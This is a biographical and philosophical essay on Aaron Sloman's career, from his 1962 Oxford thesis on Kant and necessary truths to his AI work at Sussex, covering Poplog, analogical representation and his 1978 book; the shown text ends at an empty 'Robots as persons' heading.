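# Aaron Sloman: a career from Oxford philosophy to artificial intelligence at Sussex and Birmingham

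## Cape Town, Oxford and the 1962 thesis on necessary truths

Aaron Sloman, born in 1936 in Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), is a philosopher and a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science, the study of minds as systems that process information. He was trained in mathematics and working as a philosopher when he came to AI in his thirties. He brought with him the old question of how a person can come to know, without experiment, something that could not have been otherwise.

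Sloman took a degree in mathematics and physics at Cape Town in 1956 and an Oxford doctorate in philosophy in 1962, with a thesis on necessary truths. He taught at the University of Hull until 1964 and then at the University of Sussex until 1991. Around 1969 Max Clowes, who worked on computer vision, drew him into AI. In 1971 Sloman published a paper arguing against building intelligent machines on logic alone, and in 1973 he helped to found the Sussex teaching programme that grew into the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences (COGS). His book *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* appeared in 1978. He also managed the team that developed Poplog, a system for writing AI programs, until 1991. He then moved to the University of Birmingham, which dates his retirement to 2002 (some accounts give 2001) and lists him as an honorary professor. In 2011 he returned to the question of his thesis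 with the Meta-Morphogenesis project, an inquiry into how evolution produced successive forms of information processing.

### From mathematics to philosophy

Sloman himself is the main source for how he moved from mathematics to writing on Kant, and much of the account comes from *AI and the study of mind* (2002), his talk to the Computer Conservation Society in London. He went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship, intending to continue with mathematics. He disliked some of the compulsory courses, including fluid dynamics and differential equations, and switched to a doctorate in mathematical logic under Hao Wang. They rarely met, because Wang spent much of his time in the United States developing theorem-proving techniques for IBM. Although his first supervisor was already working on mechanical reasoning, Sloman had not heard of AI when he wrote his thesis, according to a footnote in his *Natural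 Vision and Mathematics* (2016).

In the same paper, Sloman explains why he changed subject. Around 1958, as a mathematics student talking to philosophers, he decided that Immanuel Kant had come closest to describing what it was like to do mathematics, especially geometry. The philosophers told him that physics had refuted Kant. Sloman wrote this from memory nearly sixty years later, but the topic of his thesis is consistent with it.

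Biographical accounts name the Oxford philosopher David Pears as supervisor of Sloman's philosophy doctorate, though Sloman's 2002 talk names only Wang. Sloman discussed the meaning of moral words with R. M. Hare, his personal tutor at Balliol College. He also encountered the work of Gilbert Ryle, who analysed talk about the mind as talk about dispositions to behave. Margaret Boden, a colleague of many years, writes in Wyatt, Petters and Hogg's *From Animals to Robots and Back* (2014), a volume in Sloman's honour, that he at first rejected Ryle as a behaviourist and changed his mind only after learning about AI.

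### What Kant claimed about mathematics

Kant's claim draws on three distinctions that people easily confuse. *A priori* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes them by whether they concern knowledge, possibility or meaning.

A person knows something *a priori* if the knowledge does not rest on observation or experiment, and *empirically* if it does. A priori does not mean inborn. A child may need wooden blocks to learn a piece of arithmetic, but once the child understands it, the knowledge no longer depends on the blocks. A truth is *necessary* if it could not have been otherwise, and *contingent* if it could. A truth is *analytic* if logic and definitions alone are enough to establish it, and *synthetic* if they are not. *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives "Ophthalmologists are doctors" as an example of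 an analytic sentence and "Ophthalmologists are rich" as an example of a synthetic one.

Kant held that mathematical knowledge is synthetic yet a priori, and that what we know in this way is necessary. He therefore denied that the three distinctions all divide truths in the same way. On the intuitive view he rejected, a truth that could not have been otherwise is guaranteed by its words, which is also why nobody needs to check it.

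Friedman, in *Kant and the exact sciences*, quotes the passage in which Kant makes the case by comparing a philosopher with a geometer. Both are asked how the sum of a triangle's angles relates to a right angle. The philosopher has the concept of a figure enclosed by three straight lines, with "just as many angles", and can reflect on it for ever without learning anything new. The geometer draws a triangle and adds a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side. The angles at the other two corners reappear beside the angle at this one, and the three together make a straight line, so they add up to 180 degrees. The extra line was not part of the concept of a triangle. Kant calls presenting an instance like this, on paper or in the imagination, construction in *intuition*. Broad (1942) explains it with a simpler case. Reflecting on "straight" and "distance" will not show that a straight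 line is the shortest path between two points, but on Kant's view, someone who imagines two points and various lines joining them sees that it has to be.

By the time Sloman took up Kant's claim, it was "unfashionable", as Boden puts it in describing the thesis. Since Gottlob Frege in the nineteenth century, many philosophers had hoped to show that mathematics was analytic. Kant's claim has had other defenders since, including Hanna (2006), who holds in *Kant, Science, and Human Nature* that the main analytic tradition from Frege to Quine got the matter mostly wrong.

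### The thesis and its example

Sloman submitted his thesis, *Knowing and Understanding*, from St Antony's College in 1962. Its stated aim is to show that there are some synthetic necessary truths, or that synthetic a priori knowledge is possible. In the abstract he admits that this is "really a pretext" for a wider investigation of how meaning connects with truth, or understanding with knowing. After a chapter of preliminaries, he asks in Part Two how the meanings of the words in a statement help to determine the conditions under which it would be true or false. In Part Three he asks how meaning is connected with necessary truth, or how understanding a statement could be enough to know it a priori.

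Sloman confines the thesis to statements built from logical words ("all", "not") and descriptive words ("round", "scarlet"), and leaves proper names to an appendix. One of the two examples in the abstract is the sentence "Not all round tables are scarlet". The other example, "Every three-sided figure is three-angled", is a good test of what the two stages are for, although he does not class it as synthetic there.

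Anyone who understands the sentence about tables knows it would be true if there were at least one round table of some other colour, but someone has to look to find out whether there is one.

We find out whether "three-sided" applies to a figure by counting its straight edges, and whether "three-angled" applies by counting its corners. The sentence is true if no figure has three edges and some other number of corners. The two definitions alone don't rule out such a figure, because the rule for counting edges doesn't involve corners, yet nobody who understands the sentence goes looking for one.

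One way to get from three edges to three corners is to count ends. Three edges have six ends, and if the edges close off a region without gaps, the ends meet in pairs, which gives three corners. This argument covers every triangle, thin or fat, but it assumes that edges form a corner wherever they meet, and counting doesn't establish that. The outline of a running track consists of two straights and two bends, whose eight ends meet in four pairs, yet it has no corners because the bends run smoothly into the straights. This cannot happen with a triangle, because two straight edges that run smoothly into each other are just one longer edge. A Kantian will say that we grasp this fact about straightness by picturing straight lines, and that we could not have learned it from the word "three-sided", however closely we attended to it.

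Someone who examines ten thousand three-sided figures and finds three corners every time has excellent evidence about those figures and decent evidence about the next one, but has not shown that an exception is impossible. If they reported a three-sided figure with four corners, we would suspect a miscount before we suspected the theorem. Sloman says that experience may trigger a mathematical discovery, but the discovery does not rest on the experience, and no experiment can overturn it if it is "properly proved".

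An obvious way to resist this is to enrich the definition. If "figure" means a closed chain of straight edges in which each edge meets the next at an angle, then edges and corners match one for one, by logic and counting, and the sentence is analytic. Kant may have thought so, since he gives his philosopher the three angles along with the three lines and asks only for the sum of the angles.

### Non-Euclidean geometry

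The angle sum of a triangle depends on Euclid's parallel axiom, which in its familiar form states that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point off that line. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians worked out consistent geometries in which the axiom fails. Einstein then used a curved geometry in his theory of gravity, and Eddington's observations of starlight passing the Sun supported him. This led to the view Sloman met at Oxford, that what Kant had taken for a necessary truth about space was apparently not even true.

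Sloman answers that the philosophers overlooked how much of geometry survives without the parallel axiom. He says that a deep body of geometry remains, which can be extended to Euclidean, elliptical or hyperbolic geometry by adding a different axiom in its place. This is not quite right for elliptical geometry, which has no parallels. The remaining axioms already imply that parallels exist, so other axioms have to change as well. Sloman regards these results as discoveries about kinds of space, not as truths of logic or observed regularities.

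The thesis's own example still holds on a curved surface. A triangle on a globe with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles. They add up to 270 degrees instead of 180, but the triangle still has three sides and three corners. So some geometrical truths do not depend on the parallel axiom. For the others, Sloman can add a condition. If a triangle lies in a flat plane, its angles must add up to 180 degrees. He cannot rescue Kant's claim that we know a priori that the space we live in is Euclidean, but his defence does not need it.

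A harder difficulty is whether "seeing that it must be so" is reliable. Sloman has often presented a proof of the triangle's angle sum that he learned from Mary Pardoe, a mathematics teacher and former Sussex student. A pencil starts along one side of a triangle and rotates about a corner, through the angle there, until it lies along the next side. It then slides to the next corner and rotates through that angle in the same direction, and does the same at the last corner. It ends on the side where it began, pointing the opposite way. It has made half a turn, so the three angles add up to 180 degrees.

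The argument is persuasive, but watching the pencil does not reveal that the step from "reversed" to "half a turn in all" is safe only on a flat surface. On the globe, with the triangle that has three right angles, the pencil also comes back reversed, yet the angles add up to 270 degrees. Sloman accepts that mathematicians can be wrong, and cites Imre Lakatos, who showed how great ones made mistakes when exploring new ground. His claim therefore depends on the words "properly proved", and he still has to explain what makes a proof proper when it is not a proof in formal logic.

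### Geometry as logic from axioms

Mathematicians answered that last question by stating all the axioms explicitly and deriving each theorem from them by logic alone. This answer is the basis of the other main objection to Kant. David Hilbert was lecturing along these lines by 1894, and proofs of this kind do not need their diagrams. Bertrand Russell stated the philosophical conclusion in a section heading that Friedman cites: "Mathematical reasoning requires no extra-logical element." On this view, Kant needed intuition only because the logic of his day was too weak for such proofs.

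Diagrams can mislead. Norman's doctoral thesis reproduces a well-known argument that every triangle is isosceles, whose steps cite accepted rules of congruence. The argument fails because the drawing places a point inside the triangle when it falls outside. Someone working strictly from Hilbert's axioms would have to prove that the point lies inside, and could not.

Sloman replies that the ancient geometers made their discoveries without modern logic or formal systems, so these recent additions to mathematics cannot be necessary for it. Deriving a theorem from axioms two thousand years later does not explain how anyone first discovered it.

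This seems right about discovery, and it leaves open how those geometers were thinking. But it does not show that what they discovered was synthetic. Logic and definitions can be enough to establish a truth even if nobody used them to reach it. People did arithmetic on their fingers long before there was a theory of numbers, but that does not make fingers the subject of arithmetic. The reply also does not bear on curved space, where Sloman has to rely on his separate point about the parallel axiom.

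A Kantian does better to ask where the axioms came from. Hilbert chose his so that the geometry people already knew would follow from them. If we take the axioms as truths about lines and points, the synthetic knowledge has moved from the theorems into the axioms, and we can ask how anyone knows those. If we take them as mere stipulations, the theorems do become analytic, but we need another explanation of why they fit the triangles that carpenters cut. Sloman leans towards treating the axioms as truths when he remarks that geometry consists of discoveries about a type of space. That position is defensible, but the historical argument alone does not establish it.

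### Hull and the early Sussex years

By his own account, Sloman had job interviews with IBM and the University of Hull on the same day in 1962, and the IBM interviewer told him he was better suited to a university. He taught logic and philosophy of science at Hull for two years, then moved in 1964 to Sussex, where he taught a range of philosophy courses and worked on meaning, reasoning, ethics and the nature of mind. Some of this work came directly from his thesis. *Analysis* published "'Necessary', 'A Priori' and 'Analytic'" in 1965, and "Explaining Logical Necessity" followed in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society* in 1969.

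That year he also published "How to Derive 'Better' from 'Is'", whose title plays on the old question of whether a value judgement can follow from plain facts. He proposed treating "better" as a logical word, closer to "all" and "not" than to "scarlet", whose meaning stays the same whether we are comparing knives or arguments, while the standards of comparison change with the subject.

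## The turn to artificial intelligence and the Sussex programme, 1969 to 1991

### Max Clowes

The vision researcher Max Clowes joined the Experimental Psychology laboratory at Sussex in 1969, and Sloman met him at about that time. They began meeting regularly with the psychologist Keith Oatley. In a tribute to Clowes, Sloman (2001) recalls that they were trying to draft a manifesto for a new kind of research that would combine AI, psychology, philosophy and linguistics. Sloman also sat in on Clowes's undergraduate AI courses and learned some Fortran and Algol, the only programming languages on offer. He told the Computer Conservation Society that Clowes "constantly harangued" him to drop his way of doing philosophy and take up programming.

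Clowes's research was useful to a defender of Kant. He treated a line drawing rather like a sentence, with its own grammar and with the solid objects it depicts as its meaning. Like a sentence, a drawing can be grammatical and still describe something impossible. In 1971 Clowes published a method for detecting some impossible drawings of flat-sided solids, which David Huffman had found independently. Each line in the drawing stands for an edge. An edge may be convex, like the outer edge of a box, or concave, like the join between a wall and the floor, but it cannot change from one to the other partway along. The programmer also supplies rules about which edges can meet at a corner. If no labelling of the lines obeys all the rules, the drawing does not depict a flat-sided solid.

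Sloman connects this with inference. If a drawing shows a possible arrangement of blocks, and adding one more block makes it impossible, then the original drawing already implies that no block could be where the new one is. Similarly, if sentences A, B and C cannot all be true, then A and B together imply that C is false. But the program did not explain how people see such things, because people had worked out its rules by thinking about solid shapes.

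### Two kinds of representation

Clowes pressed Sloman to submit a paper to the second International Joint Conference on AI, held in London in September 1971. The paper criticised the logicist approach of building AI by stating knowledge in formal logic and drawing inferences from it. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had defended this approach in 1969. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy would achieve its goal.

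In *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, Sloman (1971) replied that logic is only one of several ways to represent a situation and reason about it. His argument depends on a distinction between Fregean and analogical representations.

A Fregean representation, named after Frege, is built by applying functions to arguments. To find "the brother of the wife of Tom", we apply "the wife of" to Tom and then apply "the brother of" to the result. The structure of the phrase matches the steps for finding the man, not the structure of the man himself. Sloman's 1975 paper *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations* gives the example of "the city 53 miles north of Brighton", a phrase that refers to London and contains the word "Brighton", although Brighton is not part of London.

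In an analogical representation, the parts stand for parts of the thing shown, and their properties and relations stand for properties and relations of those parts. On a map, for example, dots stand for towns, and the distances between dots stand for distances between towns. The correspondence can be complicated. In a perspective drawing, one thing may appear above another because it is higher, because it is further away, or, if both are on a ceiling, because it is nearer.

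English is partly analogical in Sloman's sense, so his distinction is not between words and pictures. "She shot him and kissed him" and "She kissed him and shot him" contain the same words but tell different stories, because the order of the words represents the order of the events. "She shot him after she kissed him" is Fregean because it uses a word, "after", for that relation. The two kinds of representation also differ when one thing is substituted for another. Changing one word turns "My uncle is in the garden" into "My elephant is in the garden", but a painter who replaces the uncle with an elephant will usually have to repaint some of the garden too, since an elephant hides different things.

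### Validity and efficiency

One example in the 1971 paper concerns the people in a room. All the men are students and none of the students has red hair, so none of the men has red hair.

A proof by logic starts with any man in the room. By the first premise he is a student, so by the second he does not have red hair. He could have been any of the men, so the conclusion holds for all of them.

To prove with circles that no men are redheads, we draw the circle for men inside the circle for students, and the circle for redheads outside the circle for students. The circles for men and redheads are now separate, and we cannot make them overlap without changing a premise. The proof needs no further step, because the diagram of the premises already shows the conclusion.

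Sloman claims that the argument with circles is valid in its own right, not just a hint towards the logical proof. Logicians call an inference valid if the form of the sentences and the rules of the language make it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Sloman extends this to representations of any kind. A set of representations entails another representation if their structure and the rules for interpreting them make it impossible for a situation to fit the whole set but not the other. His definition also covers a diagram of two pivoted levers joined by a string over a pulley, where an arrow on one lever determines which way the other moves. Anyone who does not see this immediately can add arrows in between, which serve as the intermediate lines of a proof.

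On this account logical validity is a special case of validity in a wider sense. Sloman thinks philosophers were referring obscurely to this wider sense when they said that we "intuit" or "see" a necessary connection. He adds that his own attempt of 1968–69 was also obscure.

Sloman asks in brackets about the overlapping circles, "How is it ruled out?", but does not answer. The question matters because being unable to draw an exception does not always show that none exists. Three circles can leave a region for every combination of three classes. Four classes can combine in sixteen ways, but four circles divide a page into at most fourteen regions, so someone who trusted the circles would wrongly conclude that some combinations were impossible. Sloman lists the limits of such methods among his unsolved problems. He also accepts that a proof is rigorous only if it states the rules that justify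 each step, and that nobody had yet worked out these rules for most kinds of diagram.

His separate claim about efficiency concerns robots. Suppose a dog has to get round a fence to reach its food. On a sketch, we can draw a straight line from the dog to the food and bend it until it no longer crosses the fence. Small changes to the line correspond to small changes in the route, so the search is orderly. But changing a word in a description may produce something unrelated, or a phrase that describes nothing. One of his examples of such a phrase is "the shape bounded by three straight sides meeting in four corners", which is familiar from his thesis.

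Maps also save work. Stating the distance between every pair of twenty towns takes 190 sentences. If we have put one town in the wrong place, we have to correct nineteen of those sentences, but on a map we only have to move one dot.

McCarthy and Hayes thought that a robot would need formal concepts of ability, causality and knowledge. Sloman thought it could begin with less. A robot that imagines only moves it is able to make does not need the concept "can". He asked whether dogs know that they cannot push houses out of the way, or never consider it.

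### The Edinburgh year

Sloman's paper attacking logic led to a year at Edinburgh. Bernard Meltzer, who headed the Department of Computational Logic there, obtained a grant from the Science Research Council to bring him and his family for 1972–73.

Sloman was still almost a beginner, and in the 1971 paper he admits that he did not know enough about computers to follow all the papers he cited by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. At Edinburgh, Bob Boyer and J Moore, who were developing a theorem prover, taught him Lisp in one five-hour session. Danny Bobrow, another visitor, taught him Logo. Bob Kowalski introduced him to logic programming, in which a program consists of logical statements and the computer runs it by proving things from them. Sloman learned most about programming from Julian Davies, who let him read the code of an AI system written in Pop-2, Edinburgh's own language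 for AI. He also met many of the doctoral students, including Geoffrey Hinton. He reckoned that he had not learned so much in a year since he was about four.

Another Edinburgh group had a robot, Freddy, that could assemble a toy car from wooden parts. It needed ten minutes or more to find the edges and regions in an image of a cup and saucer, so the researchers demonstrated it with speeded-up film. At that speed, a robot could not watch its own actions as it performed them. Sloman cites this in reply to later critics who blame the narrow assumptions of early AI researchers without knowing what the machines were like.

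He also tried out his own theory of analogical representation in his first substantial program, which he describes in *The Evolution of Poplog and Pop-11 at Sussex University* (Sloman, 1989). The program was a flat world named Eden, in which an unintelligent robot named Adam pushed and pulled things on command. Eden represented space analogically, as a rectangular grid of cells. "This made rotation difficult!" he remarks. We can slide a shape along a grid by changing its row and column numbers, but if we turn it by thirty degrees, it no longer fits the cells.

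### Hayes's reply and what Sloman withdrew

In the 1975 paper, written after his return to Sussex, Sloman took back a good deal of what he had argued earlier. He had suggested that AI researchers were neglecting analogical representations. "This was just wrong", he wrote, since any intelligent programmer uses the order of items in a list to represent a real order whenever that helps. He had also written as if people who used logic would leave their statements unsorted, when in practice they could index them.

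The most damaging point came from Hayes, who argued, in Sloman's summary, that it does not matter how an analogical representation is implemented, so long as it works. Sloman's example is an image stored as a grid of numbers. We could replace the grid with a set of Fregean statements, each giving the value at one pair of coordinates. If the statements are well indexed, a program can still go from any point to its neighbours, and so use closeness in the grid to represent closeness in the scene. Likewise, twenty statements, each giving the grid reference of one of the twenty towns, contain all the information in the 190 sentences about distances, and correcting one town's position means changing only one statement.

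Sloman accepted that suitably organised Fregean representations can provide all the benefits of analogical ones. He denied that this makes analogical representations unnecessary, because the Fregean statements would then be implementing an analogical representation. That seems right, but it greatly weakens the case against McCarthy and Hayes. Whether a representation is analogical now depends on how a program uses it, and someone committed to logic can write a program that uses statements analogically.

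He also gave an example in which picturing the situation is the wrong approach. Suppose you start in room A and move back and forth between rooms A and B. To work out where you are after 377 moves, it is much better to notice that an odd number of moves always leaves you in room B than to simulate every move.

Sloman still held that the old geometrical proofs with diagrams were valid, and he blamed the contrary view for some of the worst mathematics teaching in universities. Hayes's point does not count against this, because how a computer stores a diagram does not affect whether an argument that uses it is valid. But Sloman gave up the hope that a machine would soon reason with diagrams. He had assumed that methods people find easy would be fairly easy to program, and he now thought that getting machines to solve problems by looking at diagrams might be "many years premature".

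### The Sussex programme

Sloman returned to Sussex in October 1973. With Clowes, the psychologist Alistair Chalmers and Margaret Boden, he founded an undergraduate programme in cognitive studies within the School of Social Sciences. Boden had a degree in medicine and philosophy and a Harvard doctorate in psychology. She had been writing about AI, but Sloman had not known this.

Husbands and O'Shea, in *Coevolution of Biological and Computational Sciences at Sussex*, date the programme to 1974. Sloman gives 1973 in his histories and 1974 in his tribute to Clowes. The founders may have begun work in the autumn of 1973 and opened the programme the following year, but this is a guess. Husbands and O'Shea add that the programme owed something to what the biologist John Maynard Smith called the "Clowes-Sutherland exclusion principle", presumably a joke about how Clowes got on with Stuart Sutherland,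 the head of his laboratory.

From the start, they wanted students to build AI systems and so learn how hard it is to reproduce even a little of what people do. Students in the humanities and social sciences could take an optional, unassessed first-year course called Computers and Thought. They wrote programs that played games, made plans or analysed sentences. In one early exercise, students drew a picture in a grid of cells and wrote a program to interpret it. Sloman says these students could make "toy minds", much as other learners make toy cranes or dolls.

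Clowes designed many of the exercises. He would present a simple puzzle-solving program as a small model of the students' own lives, including their efforts to get a program to work. He also encouraged them to talk about feeling stupid, which he thought was temporary, like a bug in a program. Sloman admits he was too literal-minded to use Clowes's metaphors without qualifying them. Frustrated by the slow progress of AI, Clowes left Sussex in December 1980 to work on computing in schools. He died of a heart attack the following April.

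Programming was part of the job for staff too. In the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden*, the philosopher Andy Clark recalls that in 1984 Sussex offered him a lectureship on condition that he learned to program.

The programme grew into the school known as COGS, which brought together AI, computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology. Accounts differ over whether this happened in 1986 or 1987. Clark says "circa 1987", and two other people's memories fit the later date better. Pasha Parpia began a master's degree in 1986, when the school was still the Cognitive Studies Programme, and Phil Husbands had a job interview at the recently established school in 1988.

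Boden was the school's founding dean (Bealing, 2014, *Sussex AI expert recalls her 'light bulb moment' for Radio 4*). Sloman was one of the teaching programme's four founders, but Clark and another former colleague, Mike Sharples, give Boden the main credit for turning that small programme into a school. She also edited the series in which Sloman (1978) published *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, which has a chapter based on the 1971 paper. The university later replaced COGS with a Department of Informatics, a change Seth mentions with regret in *From COGS to Consciousness*, though the university's Centre for Cognitive Science still uses the initials.

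### Pop-11 and Poplog

At first, students submitted their programs to the university's mainframe and waited for the results, sometimes for a whole day. The founders obtained money for their own computer, a PDP-11/40, and wanted a language for it that would suit both complete beginners and research. They chose Pop-2. Sloman had tested Logo by connecting from Brighton to a computer in California, and found it too limited. The founders decided that Lisp's syntax was too sparse for people who were not used to mathematics, and that Prolog would give beginners a distorted idea of computing.

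Nobody could supply a version for their machine, so Steve Hardy, who had joined Sussex in October 1974, wrote one. The others gave him the job because neither Clowes nor Sloman had any training in computer science. He began in the summer of 1975, and by January 1976 they were teaching with his system, which he named Pop-11.

Hardy's most important addition to the language was a pattern matcher. Suppose a program has to search several lists of letters for one that contains an "e" and, later, an "i", and return the letters between them. Given the list "d e f g h i j", it should return "f g h". In most languages the programmer has to write out each step of the search, which Sloman reckons would take at least three loops in Lisp or Pascal. In Pop-11 the programmer writes a single pattern: anything, then "e", then a stretch to remember, then "i", then anything. Students could therefore write quite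 complex programs before they knew how the computer stored a list.

Pop-11 also had an incremental compiler, which translated a program into a form the machine could run, one procedure at a time, while the system was in use. A student could change one procedure and try it immediately, without rebuilding the whole program. Hardy's version translated Pop-11 into an intermediate code, which a second program ran rather slowly. In 1981 the university bought larger VAX computers, and John Gibson wrote a new version that compiled all the way to machine code. He finished it a few hours before the first class used it.

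Gibson wrote most of the new system in Pop-11 and gave users access to the tools that generated its code, so they could add whole languages. Chris Mellish used Pop-11 to write a version of Prolog, and the combination became Poplog in about 1982. The two languages could work on the same data, which made Prolog slower, but the users the team consulted preferred the flexibility. Poplog later included Common Lisp and Standard ML as well.

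Sloman managed the development team but says that others did most of the hard work. His *FAQ for comp.lang.pop* names Gibson as the chief architect from about 1981. Sloman also did some of the programming. After Hardy drafted a text editor for the system in about three weeks, Sloman moved it to the VAX and made it show two files at once. He also helped choose the language and discuss its design, but Hardy created Pop-11, and Gibson and Mellish largely built Poplog.

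The university sold Poplog commercially from about 1982. The following year, Japan's Fifth Generation project and the British government's Alvey programme created a surge of interest in AI, and there were no other good AI tools for the VAX. Systems Designers took over the marketing at about that time, and a spin-off, Integral Solutions Ltd (ISL), took it over in 1989. In 1992 ISL and Sussex won an award for reaching five million dollars in sales. ISL also used Poplog to build Clementine, a data-mining product that searches large collections of records for useful patterns. Sloman considers it the most successful commercial product based on Poplog.

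According to Sloman, Poplog paid for much of the growth of AI and cognitive science at Sussex. He was in a position to know, but he gives no financial accounts, and the five million dollars was the value of the sales, not the university's share. Public money from Alvey and the research council also helped fund Poplog's development. Sloman says the high price put many people off. The statistics company SPSS bought ISL in 1998 for its data-mining business, and Poplog then became free.

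## The Computer Revolution in Philosophy (1978) and his forecasts for intelligent machines

### Philosophy and processes

In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman argued that many of the oldest problems in philosophy are about processes, such as how someone gets from sensations to beliefs about objects, how motives produce decisions, and how a one-dimensional string of words can describe a three-dimensional scene. He also argued that philosophers lacked good tools for describing these processes, since they had little more than common sense, logic and some physics.

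Desire is one of his examples. We explain why a woman went to the kitchen by saying that she wanted a drink and believed there was water there. This doesn't explain how she found that belief among the thousands she holds, or how she weighed her thirst against her wish to stay in bed. Sloman thinks most people picture desires as forces pushing in different directions, with the strongest one winning. A programmer who wants a machine to act on its goals has to fill in the missing steps, and mistakes in those steps will soon make the machine do something silly. An explanation in a book isn't tested this way because, as Sloman writes, "Books don't behave".

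Sloman was more interested in programs than in the machines that run them. The same program can run on computers with different circuits, so an engineer who understands the circuits may not understand the program. He thought minds might be related to brains as programs are to computers. If so, a mind could in principle be stored, sent to a distant planet as a radio signal and restarted there after its body had died. He doubted that theologians would welcome this kind of resurrection, since it does not need a god.

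Sloman proposed judging philosophical writing by whether it could help someone designing a mind, a language, a society or a world. This test is better suited to questions about how a mind does something than to questions about what anyone ought to do, because a design can work well and still serve a bad purpose.

### A design for a mind

In chapter 6, Sloman sketches an architecture, or overall design, for a mind. He wants to explain how people cope with things nobody has prepared them for, such as lost keys, unfamiliar typewriters and veiled insults.

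The system has a store of beliefs and a store of motives, which include goals, principles, preferences and fears. A program called the central administrator chooses which motives to act on. It then searches a catalogue of resources, which lists the uses and side effects of each tool or procedure. If the goal is to go to Liverpool and the catalogue has no procedure for that, the administrator can look for a way to *make a plan* for going there, and find a general procedure for working out routes from an atlas.

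The administrator also uses the catalogue in reverse, to check whether a chosen procedure would serve or spoil other goals. A separate index records which current activities serve which motives. For example, someone may be using the same strategy in two games of chess when one opponent makes a move that defeats it. The player has to drop the strategy in that game and keep it in the other, so knowing that the strategy is generally useful is not enough.

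Meanwhile, other programs, called monitors, watch for anything important. Some constantly run simple tests, such as checking whether anyone is calling your name. Others are set up for a particular task and may need considerable skill. For example, a monitor that guards against dividing by zero has to recognise that a² + (a + b)(b − a) − b² equals zero, because the middle term is b² − a² and everything cancels.

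Monitors also let the system benefit from accidents. For example, someone looking for both a screwdriver and something to eat with is more likely to realise that a table knife could turn a screw. Other programs review records of past successes and failures to find procedures that need changing.

Sloman admits that his specification in chapter 6 is "ludicrously brief" and that experienced programmers could not build the system from it. This is awkward because he thinks theories of mind should run as programs, and nobody could run this one to see where it failed. But the design sets a higher standard for other theories, many of which explain one ability but not how it works with the rest. Sloman later said that much of his research over the following decades, including the Cognition and Affect project at Birmingham, had elaborated or corrected this chapter.

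### POPEYE

Sloman and his Sussex colleagues built POPEYE, a working program for one part of a mind. It read words in pictures made of dots. In one picture, rows of dots mark the edges of flat bars, and the bars form the overlapping capital letters of "EXIT". The researchers could make a picture harder to read by adding stray dots or deleting some of the real ones. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Sloman had met at Edinburgh, co-wrote one of the papers on this work.

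Most people see the word quickly, although small parts of the picture are ambiguous when viewed through a hole in a sheet of paper. It is hard to tell which dots belong together without knowing what they depict, and vice versa.

Sloman describes how POPEYE first sampled the picture until it found a few rows of dots that were clearly lines, then searched near the boldest lines for weaker evidence. Two parallel lines suggested a bar, and joined bars suggested a letter. For instance, a vertical bar with a horizontal one extending left from its middle is probably part of an H, so there should be another vertical bar further left.

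The program also worked downwards from words. If it had found E, X and T, with something unclear before the T, it could guess that the unclear letter was I. It could then work out where the edges of the I should be, and even that some dots were missing. Processes at all these levels ran at the same time and could interrupt one another. In some earlier programs, only one process was in control at any moment, and the program could get stuck if that process followed a wrong lead without detecting it.

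These methods depended on what Sloman calls a "cognitively friendly" world, in which the obvious clues are usually right. POPEYE performed poorly if a picture was too messy. Its pictures also had no curves, movement or real depth, and people had supplied its knowledge of letters and bars. The program showed that a machine could read such pictures by combining clues from several levels, but not that people read them in the same way, and Sloman was careful not to claim that it did.

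### Explaining what is possible

In chapter 2, Sloman defends this kind of result as science. Scientists look for laws, but he thinks they also discover what kinds of thing can exist or happen, and explain how this is possible. For example, the theory of chemical bonds explains how many compounds are possible, and a theory of grammar explains how someone can produce a sentence that nobody has said before.

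Karl Popper, who greatly influenced Sloman, held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation. Sloman replies that observation cannot refute a theory which says only that something is possible. A psychological theory might imply, for example, that a person could count backwards from ninety-nine to one to the tune of "Silent Night". One performance would show that this is possible, but even if nobody ever did it, that would not show it is impossible.

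He holds that some such theories are better than others. A good one makes clear what it does and does not cover, and accounts for fine detail. It must not assume what it is meant to explain, as when someone explains thinking by a soul that already thinks. It also should not explain too much. If people repeatedly look for something the theory allows and never find it, the theory becomes less credible, although it has not been disproved.

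Two American reviewers, Hofstadter and the philosopher Stephen Stich, criticised this chapter. Hofstadter (1980), who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, reviewed the book for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. His opening, quoted on Sloman's PhilPeople page, describes Sloman as convinced that philosophers and other students of the mind had a revolution happening "right under their noses". Stich's review appeared in the *Philosophical Review* in 1981. According to Sloman, Stich and others rejected his claim that explanations of possibilities are a core part of science even when they cannot be falsified.

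Sloman put Stich's review online in December 2014, with a reply. In his notes to the online edition of the book, he maintains his position and states it more precisely. He contrasts "shallow" science, which finds laws and correlations, with "deep" science, which extends our understanding of what can exist. He says the best explanations are generative, meaning that they show how new kinds of thing can be built from simpler ones, as in chemistry.

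The chemical example helps Sloman less than it seems to. The theory of bonds also implies that some combinations of atoms will not form stable compounds, and chemists can test that. Perhaps we admire the theory because it excludes so much, in which case Popper would not object to it. Sloman has a better case when people doubt that something is possible. One working program is enough to refute the claim that no machine could read overlapping letters. But it is a much weaker answer to the question of how people read, since many different programs might perform the same task.

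### Forecasts for philosophers and schools

Sloman predicted in 1978 that "within a few years" it would be fair to call philosophers professionally incompetent if they did not know the main developments in AI. He wrote that teaching ethics or metaphysics without AI would be as irresponsible as leaving quantum theory out of a physics degree. In the preface he extended the warning to psychologists, educationalists and psychiatrists.

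Sloman was badly wrong about the timing. More than twenty years later, a reviewer of *The Digital Phoenix*, a collection of 26 essays on how computing was influencing philosophy, could still present his book as a forerunner of the theme. Philosophers went on teaching most of their subject without AI, and few people thought them incompetent. By late 2026, nearly half a century after the book, it would be hard to defend a philosopher of mind who knew nothing about AI, mainly because the machines have become so capable. Sloman had instead expected philosophers to need AI because building programs would clarify their own concepts.

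He also hoped that children would learn to think by programming. In a later note he complains that schools instead taught "information cooking", showing pupils how to use word processors and browsers, which he compares to teaching cookery in place of chemistry. He largely credits the Computing at School organisation, which began in 2009, with bringing programming into British classrooms, but regrets that pupils seldom use it to model minds.

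### Robots as persons

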